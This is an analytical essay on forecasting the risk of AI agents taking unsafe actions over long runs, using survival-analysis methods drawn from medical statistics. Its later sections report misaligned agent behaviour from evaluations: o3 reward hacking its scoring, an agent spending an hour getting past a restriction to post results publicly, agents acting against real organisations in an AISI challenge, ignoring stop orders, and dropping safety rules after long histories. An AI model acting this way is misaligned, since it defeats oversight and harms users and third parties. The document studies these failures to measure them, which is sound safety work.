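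Even experts may find several models credible that give very different results. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) describes an appraisal of a drug for oesophageal cancer in which NICE's committee found four survival models credible. The most optimistic implied about twice the health benefit of the least optimistic.

Chen, Leontyeva and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks*, checked projections against decades of Swedish cancer records. They divided patients diagnosed from 1981 to 1990 into 15 groups by age and type of cancer, most with thousands of people. They then hid all outcomes after a chosen year, fitted nine kinds of curve to the remaining data, and compared the projections with the real outcomes.

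With two years of data, projections of the share of patients alive at ten years ranged from 67 percentage points too low to 27 too high, at an extrapolation ratio of only 5. With five years of data, projections from the most flexible curves, called *splines*, were all within five points. The number of patients was the same, so the improvement came from longer follow-up. Chen and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which the length of follow-up affected projections more than the number of patients did.

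Shorter projections have generally been more accurate. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) examined 11 NICE appraisals of cancer immunotherapies, seven of which used piecewise models. For the ten that had survival data at the time, it compared the manufacturers' projections with later results from the same trials. About nine months after the original data ended, the projected share of patients alive was between 9.2 percentage points too low and 4.6 points too high. These projections did not extend far beyond the data, however. For the trial with the longest follow-up, a projection from 47 months of data was compared with results at 60 months, a period about 1.3 times as long.

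Bullement, Latimer and Bell Gorrod (2019), in *Survival extrapolation in cancer immunotherapy*, looked more closely at that trial, which tested the drug ipilimumab against advanced melanoma. The manufacturer's piecewise model used the trial's survival curve for the first two years, a separate curve fitted to the later trial data for years 2 to 5, and registry data after that. Using trial data with at least three years of follow-up, it predicted that 17.5% of patients on ipilimumab would be alive at five years, close to the actual 18.1%. Several models without outside data predicted 10.1% to 13.2%. The piecewise model overestimated survival in the comparison group, predicting 11.0% when the actual figure was 8.1%.

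Bullement and colleagues credit outside information for the accurate predictions. This can't explain the piecewise model's success, because the model switched to registry data only after year 5. Fitting a separate curve to the later trial data is a more likely explanation.

The same trial shows that the end of a dataset can be misleading. In the three-year data, the hazard for patients on ipilimumab seemed to rise near the end, when few patients remained under observation. The rise disappeared in the five-year data. A piecewise model that took its last rate from those final months would have projected a temporary fluctuation decades into the future.

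A method that works for one product can fail for a similar one. *The "hazards" of extrapolating survival curves* (Davies, Briggs and colleagues, 2013) checked projections from 8 years of data on two hip implants against 16 years of results. The projections were very good for one implant and much poorer for the other.

Outside data helped most when models extrapolated far beyond the data they were fitted to. For Swedish colon-cancer patients in their sixties, splines fitted to ten years of data overestimated life expectancy by more than three years. When Chen and colleagues incorporated the general population's death rates, the error fell to about a tenth of a year. Patients eventually face those death rates whatever happens to their cancer. Agents have no equivalent background rate for unsafe actions, so the nearest substitute would be logs from earlier long runs.

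A piecewise model can include such logs directly. Rutherford and colleagues describe another appraisal of ipilimumab, for previously treated melanoma patients, in which the company used trial data for the early years and registry hazards from year 6. In the running example, suppose a similar agent's logs contained 20 unsafe actions in 200,000 steps, spread evenly between steps 51 and 5,000. Using that rate for the rest of the run would give a risk of 39%, with an interval from 26% to 54% instead of 5% to 76%.

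The narrower interval is justified only if the two agents have the same hazard late in a run. Rutherford and colleagues add that outside data must suit the patients still at risk at each point. This is a serious difficulty for agents too, because the runs that reach step 4,000 may mostly be those where the agent is stuck on a hard task, and a new agent may get stuck on different tasks.

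## When tasks differ in risk

An agent may be safe on most tasks and dangerous on a few. The hazard calculated across all its test episodes can then fall as the episodes progress, even though no single run is getting safer. Runs on the dangerous tasks tend to reach an unsafe action early and drop out of the calculation, so safe tasks make up a growing share of the runs that remain.

Demographers have found this effect in human deaths. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) built life tables for populations whose members differ in how long they are likely to live. They concluded that standard methods, which ignore these differences, underestimate how fast individuals age. The frailest people die first, so the survivors at each age are hardier as a group than the original population.

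Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, show the effect with just two groups. If π(t) is the first group's share of the survivors at time t, then

pooled hazard = π(t) × h₁ + (1 − π(t)) × h₂

In one of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, 80% of a population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest has a constant hazard of 0.01. The pooled hazard starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 by time 75, because the higher-hazard group has shrunk to about 9% of the survivors. Similarly, released prisoners reoffend at a rate that declines with time since release. Vaupel and Yashin point out that this need not mean that any ex-prisoner is becoming less likely to reoffend, since some may have reformed and others may not have.

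### The same test, two different long runs

In the running example, suppose each of the 1,000 episodes uses a different task. On 1% of tasks, the agent has a hazard of 0.0139 at every step, and on the rest it has none. About ten episodes then involve a risky task, and each has a 50% chance of an unsafe action within 50 steps. The expected total is five unsafe actions, as in the test. The pooled hazard halves over the episode, from 0.00014 to 0.00007, but five events are far too few to detect the decline.

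The risk of a 5,000-step run depends on what the agent does in it. If the agent continues one task throughout, an unsafe action is almost certain when the task is risky and impossible when it isn't, so the overall risk is about 1%, the share of tasks that are risky. If the agent does a hundred fresh 50-step tasks, each has a separate 0.5% risk, and the chance of at least one unsafe action is 39%.

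| Tasks in the run | Steps per task | Risk per task | Risk over 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.07% | 49% |

The figure for a hundred tasks matches the constant-hazard projection because the hazard resets at the start of each task. This holds only if the agent carries nothing over from one task to the next.

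A Weibull projection would be wrong for both kinds of run. With enough unsafe actions to estimate the shape parameter k precisely, a Weibull fit to this mixture of tasks would give a k of about 0.85 and a projected risk of 22%.

To choose the right row of the table, the developer has to know what makes a task risky and how often it changes. An agent that answers a queue of emails could find malicious instructions in any of them, so each email is a new draw. But if the danger is a file of passwords in a customer's folder, it is present in every task the agent does for that customer. A hundred tasks in that folder count as one draw, and the risk is about 1% again.

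That 1% is an average, and no individual task has a 1% risk. If a user assigns a risky task, the agent is practically certain to take an unsafe action within 5,000 steps. Long tasks may also be risky more often than short ones. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents faced with hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. If the tasks that need 5,000 steps are harder than the test tasks, and 10% of them are risky, a run consisting of one such task has a 10% risk of an unsafe action.

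### A falling hazard that hides a rising one

Mixing groups can also hide a rising risk. Vaupel and Yashin describe a population in which one group has a high, constant hazard and the other has a low but rising one. The pooled hazard falls as the first group dies out, then rises with the hazard of the second. Early data alone would show a steady decline, although neither group's hazard was falling.

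Suppose that, in the running example, the 99% of tasks that seemed safe have a hazard that starts near zero and rises by one ten-millionth at each step. This adds only about 0.1 to the expected number of unsafe actions in the test, and the pooled hazard still falls from the first step to the fiftieth. But by step 5,000, the hazard on these tasks has reached 0.0005, and the risk of a single-task run is 72% instead of 1%. A developer who saw the pooled hazard fall and took the constant-hazard figure of 39% as an upper limit would greatly underestimate the risk.

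Comparisons between two agents can mislead in the same way, even if the developer assigns their tasks at random. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of a medical treatment that helps only frail patients. As frail patients in both the treated and untreated groups die, the difference between the groups shrinks, and the experimenter may conclude that the treatment is wearing off.

If a safeguard halved the agent's hazard on risky tasks, the expected number of unsafe actions in a test of 1,000 episodes would fall from five to about three. After about step 100, though, the agent with the safeguard would have the higher pooled hazard, because more of its runs on risky tasks would still be going. By the end of a single 5,000-step task, both versions would have the same 1% risk, because even half the original hazard makes an unsafe action almost certain on a risky task of that length.

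### Repeated failures on the same tasks

Several tests suggest that misbehaviour concentrates in particular tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 sometimes cheated the scoring system instead of doing its task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, one of METR's task suites, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task it cheated in every run. The ratio between the suites is rough because METR used another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs but inspected every run of three RE-Bench task families by hand.

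In *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, o3 cheated in all ten runs of a task about optimising model training. Clarifying the instructions made no difference, but adding a different instruction reduced the number to three in ten. A small change in wording can therefore change a task's hazard.

*ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated office software, includes a task on which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite failed in all ten runs of one configuration, each time by sharing confidential contracts in a single call. When an agent fails a task this quickly and consistently, episode length hardly matters, and nearly all the uncertainty is about whether the agent will get such a task.

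Ordinary task failures are also concentrated in certain tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) looked at sets of METR runs in which the same model attempted the same task several times. In 83% of these sets, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length, and the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of sets. Tasks of the same length must therefore differ considerably in difficulty, unless something else makes the outcomes match.

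### What a single success curve can show

Hamilton and Ord claim that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. They inferred this from a curve of success against task length, and every point on that curve averages over easy and hard tasks. Zhao calculated how much this averaging could distort the result.

In Zhao's model, a task that takes a human t minutes has a cumulative hazard of

Z × (t/s)ᵏ

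where Z is the task's hidden difficulty and k is the shape within a task, which is the same for all tasks. If the differences in Z are large, many hard tasks fail even when they are short, and many easy ones succeed even when they are long. The pooled curve then declines more gently than the curve for any single task, so a Weibull fitted to it has a shape below the true k.

Pooling tasks that differ in risk can lower the apparent Weibull shape but can't raise it. Zhao proved that a pooled Weibull curve with shape κ is compatible with any within-task shape k that is at least κ, but with no smaller k. The same is true of METR's log-logistic curve, with its slope β in place of κ. In one simulation, every task had a constant hazard (k = 1), but a Weibull fit to the pooled results gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models are therefore lower limits on k, so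 the hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

For the log-logistic curve, a constant hazard remains possible if the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, are almost exactly on that boundary. A ratio clearly above a quarter would imply a rising hazard, but no ratio can establish a falling one.

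Mixing could also explain part of the difference between AI models and humans. Hamilton attributed the low human shape parameter of 0.37 to better error correction. But METR's human curve combines people of different abilities. Ord noted in 2025 that the hazard could therefore appear to fall even if each person's hazard were constant.

### What a second run adds

Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed half the time if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, but only a quarter of the time if every task is a coin toss. The agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ, and Zhao uses it to recover the shape hidden by mixing the tasks.

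For a task with difficulty Z, the chance that one run succeeds is

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)ᵏ)

If runs of the same task are independent, the chance that two both succeed is p². Squaring doubles the exponent, and the 2 can move inside the brackets:

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)ᵏ) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)ᵏ)

Two successes on a task of length t are therefore as likely as one success on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Since this holds for every value of Z, it holds for the average over all tasks. On a log₂ axis, where each unit is a doubling of length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. The shift is one doubling if the hazard is constant, less than one if the hazard rises, and more than one if it falls.

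The table below uses one of Zhao's examples, a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. The single-run curve is the same for all three shapes.

| Within-task shape k | One run succeeds at the 50% horizon | Two runs both succeed | Length at which one run does as badly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times the horizon |
| 1 (constant) | 50% | 36% | 2 times |
| 2 (rising) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times |

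Testing whether the hazard rises or falls doesn't require assuming a Weibull. Two runs of a task always have twice the cumulative hazard of one. If the average hazard within a task never rises, doubling the task's length at most doubles its cumulative hazard, so the shift must be at least one doubling. A shift clearly below one is therefore evidence against both a falling and a constant hazard. The reverse doesn't hold, because a measured shift above one could come from a hazard that falls over some lengths and rises over others.

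### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied this method to METR's two public releases of run-level data. The first has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks and some runs, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

No result supported a falling hazard. Zhao calculated 626 intervals for 1/k from all pairs of runs, covering different models and ways of selecting or weighting the tasks, and another 43 from pairs of runs made at different times. None of the 95% intervals was entirely above one. This doesn't rule out a falling hazard, since many of the intervals include values on both sides of one.

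For the leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes), the data suggest a rising hazard. The main threat to this finding is that runs launched together may agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault. This extra agreement makes the shift look too small and the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches by start time and compared only runs from different batches.

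| Model | First release: 1/k (95% interval) | Second release: 1/k (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
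| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

In the first release, the intervals for all five leading models are below 1, and the best estimates correspond to k between 2.3 and 4.1. For o3 and GPT-5, the single-run curve already suggested a rising hazard because its estimated slope was above 1.

The second release gives weaker support. It has ten leading models, but only five had enough tasks with runs in different batches, and the intervals for three of those five are below one. The result also depends on how METR obtained the human times. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR used an expert's value for 29% of the tasks because it had no valid timings. When Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed, none of the ten leading models had an interval below one, even with all pairs of runs. Zhao suggests that errors in the recorded times or differences between the kinds of task could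 explain this, but the data don't show which is responsible.

All these results assume that hard tasks are equally common at every length, that the single-run curve is log-logistic, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun didn't depend on difficulty in a way that changed with length. Zhao gives an example in which breaking the last assumption raises the estimated shift from 1 to 1.73. Comparing different batches doesn't help if something makes runs agree across all batches. The intervals also don't account for the large number of comparisons.

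### Is a longer task a shorter one continued?

The most important assumption is that a task that takes a human two hours behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data can't test this. Without the assumption, k describes how quickly failure becomes more likely from shorter tasks to longer ones. A k above 1 could then mean that agents' mistakes compound as they work, or that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents.

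*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an alternative to treating a long task as a chain of short ones. A Bradley–Terry score, like a chess rating, measures a competitor's strength from the results of contests. On this view, a task's length indicates how strong an opponent it is, and we can't infer from the success curve what happens in the middle of a run.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each task's difficulty for AI models. They found that difficulty hardly increases with length for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, although it rises steadily at other lengths. This is hard to reconcile with the chain. If a 30-minute task were a 2-minute task continued, this would mean that agents hardly ever fail between minute 2 and minute 30. It seems more likely that METR's short and long tasks in this range differ in kind.

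Zhao proposes settling the question by giving agents the same task at several lengths and running each version repeatedly. Each shorter version would be the start of the next longer one.

### Repeating tasks in a safety test

A test for unsafe actions has an advantage over METR's data because its logs record the step at which each unsafe action occurred. By running a single task many times for up to 50 steps, a developer can estimate that task's hazard at each step. This avoids having to compare short tasks with long ones, or assume that a long task is the continuation of a short one.

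A quick first check is to rerun the tasks that produced unsafe actions. In the running example, the developer could run each of those five tasks ten more times. If only 1% of tasks are risky, as in the mixture above, about 25 of the 50 new episodes should contain an unsafe action. If all tasks are equally risky, the expected number is 0.25. The new episodes can therefore distinguish these two explanations, which the original thousand episodes could not do. The calculation must leave out the original five episodes because the developer chose these tasks based on their results.

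If the new unsafe actions come mostly early in the repeated runs of one task, differences between tasks can't explain the pattern, and the hazard on that task probably does fall as a run goes on. The repeats should start at different times and use the agent's normal randomness, or they may agree for reasons unrelated to the task's risk.

Rerunning only the failures doesn't show how risk varies among the other tasks, so the developer should also repeat a random selection of tasks. The developer should keep tasks on which no unsafe action ever occurs, because dropping them can distort the estimates. In one of Zhao's calculations, removing the tasks that every model or no model solved raised the estimated shift from 1 to 1.69. In the running example, keeping only the risky tasks would raise the apparent risk of a 50-step episode from 0.5% to 50%.

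Some safety evaluations already repeat their tasks. For example, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its twelve scenarios ten times per model. But twelve scenarios is a small sample for estimating how common risky tasks are, and each repeat uses an episode that could have tested a new task.

A forecast can account for differences in risk between tasks only if the published results identify the task behind each episode. Five unsafe actions in 1,000 episodes could come from five tasks that failed once each or from one task that failed five times. The forecast also has to state how many separate tasks the 5,000 steps will contain and whether the files, permissions and users change between them.

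## What agent tests show about hazard over time

To choose between these curves, a developer would need to run one agent on the same tasks for different lengths of time and record the step at which each run's first unsafe action occurred. Each available study provides only part of this evidence. One varied episode length, another varied how much the agent had read before it acted, and several labelled the step at which runs became unsafe.

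### Four turns compared with ten

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces. In each episode, a second model plays someone who presses the agent to overstep its authority, for example by closing a building permit while a fire inspection is pending. A turn is one message from this attacker and the agent's response. The main evaluation covered 1,072 scenarios and 12 models, with at most four turns per episode.

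To find out whether four turns were too few, the researchers divided 180 scenarios among five models and ran each scenario once with a limit of four turns and once with a limit of ten. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Scenarios | Number | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns | Constant-hazard projection for 10 turns | Implied k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
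| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% | 76% | 0.20 |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% | 92% | 0.53 |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% | 92% | 0 |
| The other 14 categories | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% | 60% | 0.18 |

"Long-horizon instability" means that small errors and gaps in memory add up over many steps. "Objective drift" means that the agent gradually replaces its original goal with another.

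With a constant hazard, the 56.7% of episodes that were safe after four turns would shrink to 0.567^2.5, or 24%, after ten. The risk would then be 76%, far above the observed 49.4%. The cumulative hazard rose only from 0.568 to 0.682, so the projection rule gives

k = ln(0.682/0.568) / ln(10/4) = 0.20

Chance is unlikely to explain such a low value. The reported p-value of 0.035 implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe under the ten-turn limit, while 6 went from unsafe to safe. Those 6 reversals show that the ten-turn episodes were new runs rather than continuations of the four-turn ones. A rough 95% range for the increase is 1 to 11 percentage points, which puts k between about 0.03 and 0.36.

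In the running example, a k of 0.2 would give a risk of only 1.2% over 5,000 steps. Using that value here would be a mistake, because it may have little to do with how the hazard changes within a run.

Episodes can end before the four-turn or ten-turn limit if the agent gives a final answer. Such an episode counts as safe but doesn't test the agent on later turns. With the four-turn limit, 102 episodes were safe, and with the ten-turn limit, a net 11 more were unsafe. A constant hazard would predict that increase if only about 19 of the 102 had continued past turn 4.

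Differences between scenarios could produce the same numbers. Suppose the agent has a 40% chance of an unsafe action at every turn in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The overall unsafe rate would be 43.5% after four turns and 49.7% after ten, almost exactly as observed, although the hazard never changes within a run. Large differences are likely here because the five models ranged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the much older GPT-4o-mini. In a separate comparison by Jia and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an unsafe rate of 0.9% and GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 65.6%.

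The researchers also included extra scenarios from the two categories they expected to be most sensitive to length. If those categories had their normal weight of two in sixteen, the overall rates would be about 35% and 40%. The implied k would still be about 0.2, so the extra scenarios affect the level of risk much more than how it changes over time.

The result is harder to apply to ordinary use because the attacker adapts to what the agent has just done. If the agent pauses to ask for approval, the attacker presses it to go ahead anyway. A coding agent working alone overnight does not face this kind of pressure at each step. Its hazard may be much lower, and there is no particular reason to expect that hazard to change over time in the same way.

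Labelling errors add uncertainty. GPT-5.4 played the attacker, judged the episodes and was also one of the five tested agents. In a check of 160 episodes from the main evaluation, individual human labels agreed with its verdicts 78% of the time. Errors at that rate could account for part of a six-point increase or hide part of a larger one.

### When the unsafe actions happened

Jia and colleagues also went through 170 unsafe episodes from the 12 models and found the earliest unsafe decision in each. In 93 of them (55%), it came within the agent's first two turns.

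A Weibull hazard with k = 0.2 falls so steeply that about 90% of the failures in a four-turn episode would come in the first two turns. A constant hazard would put about 57% there, which is close to the observed share. The half-and-half mixture above would put 74% there, so it doesn't fit well either. The hazard seems to have been fairly steady for four turns, with few new failures after that, and no single Weibull curve has that pattern.

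The mismatch could also come from the choice of episodes. The 170 episodes are not a random sample, since 50 come from Llama 3.3 70B and most other models account for exactly 10 or 20 each. Counting the first unsafe actions at each turn and the episodes still running at that turn would settle the question. The test software records the data needed for both counts.

The timing differed greatly between models:

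| Model | Unsafe episodes examined | First unsafe decision in turns 1–2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 20 | 4 |

The two Gemini models suggest that the timing of an agent's failures may not match its predecessor's. The newer model had a lower unsafe rate overall, but the failures examined all came late. A developer who assumed that it would fail early, as the older one did, might have stopped the test after two turns and found almost nothing. The comparison covers only ten episodes per model, possibly from different scenarios, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a split of nine to none.

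The timing also varied with the kind of unsafe action. In all six episodes where an agent made a decision reserved for a human, it did so in the first two turns. In the four episodes where an agent ignored an order to stop, it did so later, perhaps because such orders usually come after the work has begun.

Several newer datasets label the time of unsafe actions more precisely. *StepSafe* (2026) marks three points in an unsafe run: the first action that reveals where the run is heading, the first that is itself unsafe, and the first that does irreversible harm. This reference is about predicting the second, which includes failed attempts. *PASTABench* (2026), with 1,139 runs, marks the earliest warning sign and the turn from which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. *DreamGuard* applies the rule described earlier to unsafe runs from four existing benchmarks. Since the definitions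 differ, the same run could have a different event time in each dataset.

These labels are meant for training or testing monitors that should intervene in time. Estimating a hazard also requires the length of every safe run by the same agent on the same mix of tasks. If most of the unsafe actions in a collection came at step 5, for example, step 5 might be dangerous, or few runs might have lasted until step 10. A collection that mixes agents and benchmarks can't show which explanation is right, even if every label is correct.

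### Forgotten rules

The best evidence that the hazard can rise comes from Shen and colleagues, whose GPT-5.5 results were cited earlier as a reason to expect k above 1. In the failure they named GHOST, an agent stops following a safety rule that is still in its history, even though the user means well and nobody is attacking the agent.

In a typical scenario, the user asks the agent to delete a data file but back it up first. The next 84 messages cover other subjects, such as Japanese literature and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the task and delete the file, without mentioning the backup. Software checks whether the agent made the backup before it tried to delete anything.

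These 103 scenarios cover email, finance, files, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Each has four versions, with a short or long history and with or without a reminder of the rule in the final request. The researchers ran every version five times per model. The table shows how often the agent finished the task but broke the rule.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, not repeated | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, not repeated |
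| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

In 11.5% of matched pairs, GPT-5.5 followed the rule when the final request repeated it but broke it when the request did not. The other models, like GPT-5.5, did worst after a long history without a reminder. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, often broke the rule after a long history even with a reminder, so weaker models may have other problems with long histories.

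"Long" here refers to how much the agent has read before it acts. It reads 6,000 to 6,176 tokens of ordinary chat, then gets at most five calls to the model. The experiment therefore compares the hazard over a short series of actions at two distances from the rule. Two distances aren't enough to show how the hazard changes with distance, so we don't know whether the rate would be 12% or 60% after 100,000 tokens.

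The relevant distance may also be short for an agent run. An agent that adds 500 tokens to its history at each step would reach 6,000 tokens at step 12. If reading tool results weakened a rule as much as this chat did, much of the increase in hazard would show up in 50-step episodes.

Reminding the agent of the rule seems to undo most of the effect. When extra software found the relevant rule and put it back into the current request, the rate for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 31.1% to 4.3%. The hazard of this kind of failure may depend more on how far back the rule last appeared than on the step number. An agent whose software repeats the rules every 20 steps could have about the same hazard at step 4,000 as at step 40.

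### When a violation becomes certain

Shen and colleagues also proved a theorem about runs with an unlimited number of safety-critical opportunities. Let hₖ be the chance that the agent breaks a rule at the kth opportunity, given the full history up to that point and no earlier violations. Suppose there are fixed numbers ε₁, ε₂ and so on such that hₖ is at least εₖ after every possible safe history. If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … grows without limit, the agent will eventually break a rule with probability 1.

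The proof takes two steps. The chance of getting through opportunity k safely is at most 1 − εₖ, so

chance of n safe opportunities ≤ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − εₙ) ≤ exp(−(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ))

The right-hand side goes to zero as the sum grows.

The condition on the sum is essential. In the paper's counterexample, the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the agent has a 29% chance of staying safe forever.

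Even when the theorem applies, the violation may come too late to matter. Suppose the hazard at opportunity k is 0.01/k. The sum of the hazards grows without limit, so a violation is certain eventually. But the risk is only about 9% after 5,000 opportunities, and it takes around 10³⁰ opportunities to reach 50%. To estimate the risk in a run of fixed length, the developer still needs to know how large the hazards are.

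No test can confirm the condition, because it covers every safe history and every future opportunity. The 12.4% for GPT-5.5 is an average over 103 scenarios, and the model may never fail in many of them, so the figure is not a lower bound of this kind.

The published uncertainty supports this reading. The 95% interval for the 11.5% rate is 6.4% to 17.1%, or about 5.3 points either way. That margin would be about 2.8 points if the five repetitions of a scenario were independent, and about 6.2 if they always had the same outcome. The published margin is much closer to the second figure, so GPT-5.5 tended to fail repeatedly in the same scenarios.

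As with the risky and safe tasks discussed earlier, this limits what the 12.4% rate implies for a longer run. Ten independent opportunities would carry a total risk of 73%. But if the agent either always fails or never fails in a given scenario, repeating one scenario ten times would leave the risk at 12.4%.

Shen and colleagues list other ways the condition can fail. The software may clear the context, someone may restate the rule, or the agent may reach a state from which it can no longer do the forbidden thing. They present the theorem as a warning about agents with a persistent hazard, not as proof that every agent must eventually break a rule.

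### Two incidents

OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives an approximate time for one event. During an internal evaluation, the model spent about an hour finding a way past a restriction and then posted its results publicly, despite instructions to post them only to Slack. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task. A half-hour test would have recorded the run as safe if it counted only the public post, but counting attempts to get past the restriction might have revealed the problem sooner.

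We can't tell from the time of a single incident whether the hazard was rising. OpenAI looked back at this case because something had gone wrong, and its post doesn't include the number of other runs that lasted an hour without trouble. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access with new safeguards, but without the number of steps in that period, we can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the hazard.

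The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its August 2026 *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, such as trying to get malicious code accepted into a public software project. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

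The report lists 19 unsanctioned actions, but only ten can be the first in a run. The other nine are repeats, mostly from one sustained effort by a single agent. Counting all 19 as separate events would nearly double the estimated hazard.

The risk also varied widely across models, so the overall rate of 8% does not describe any of them well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the remaining one, or 3% of its 35 runs. The other five models accounted for none in their combined 44 runs.

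AISI dates the behaviour to 25 to 28 July but gives no data on steps. For Mythos 5, the cumulative hazard over a run was about 0.23. The average hazard per step would be 0.0023 if the runs averaged 100 steps, or 0.00023 if they averaged 1,000. In either case, the unsafe actions could have come at the beginning or the end of a run.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The hazard at step 1 of a later run could depend on what an earlier agent had done at step 500. A forecast that uses only the step count within each run would not account for this.

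Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt may have raised the hazard, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

### Task failure by length

There is far more data on how often agents fail at longer tasks. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 episodes. They grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. With the standard agent software, the average success rates were:

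| Human time | Success rate | Implied cumulative hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.27 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.51 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.68 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.65 |

A cumulative hazard never decreases, so the last row can't be a continuation of the row above it. The groups contain different tasks, and those in the longest group were slightly easier for the agents, partly because the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much work it takes an agent. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes a person just as long may need 15 to 25. Partial-credit scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest, while scores on document tasks barely changed.

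Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability decays faster than a constant hazard would imply. One of their examples, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a 30–120 minute task is treated as four times as long, a constant hazard predicts 33% success, and the actual rate was 22%. But the same calculation for all ten models predicts an average of 46%, below the actual 50.5%. The conclusion depends on which models are considered and on the assumed factor of four.

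In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, a constant hazard best described how success varied with length in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in long runs, average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. The paper cites this as evidence that the hazard rises, but a constant hazard can also produce such a drop, because the average includes steps taken after the first error and the paper reports that agents rarely recover from one. For example, an agent with a constant 2% chance of a first error at each step, and no ability to recover, would average 90% accuracy over its first ten steps and 60% over steps 21 to 30.

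Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this problem by recording only the first event, an agent's early claim of a reward. Across eight models, 6.2% of agents claimed it at the first step and 17.6% did so within 20 steps. If the hazard had stayed at its first-step level, 72% would have claimed it within 20 steps.

The average combines very different patterns. Hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second, late period of risk that a shorter test could have missed. Hazard also depended on the prompt. Telling the agent to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of claiming at any given step by almost nine.

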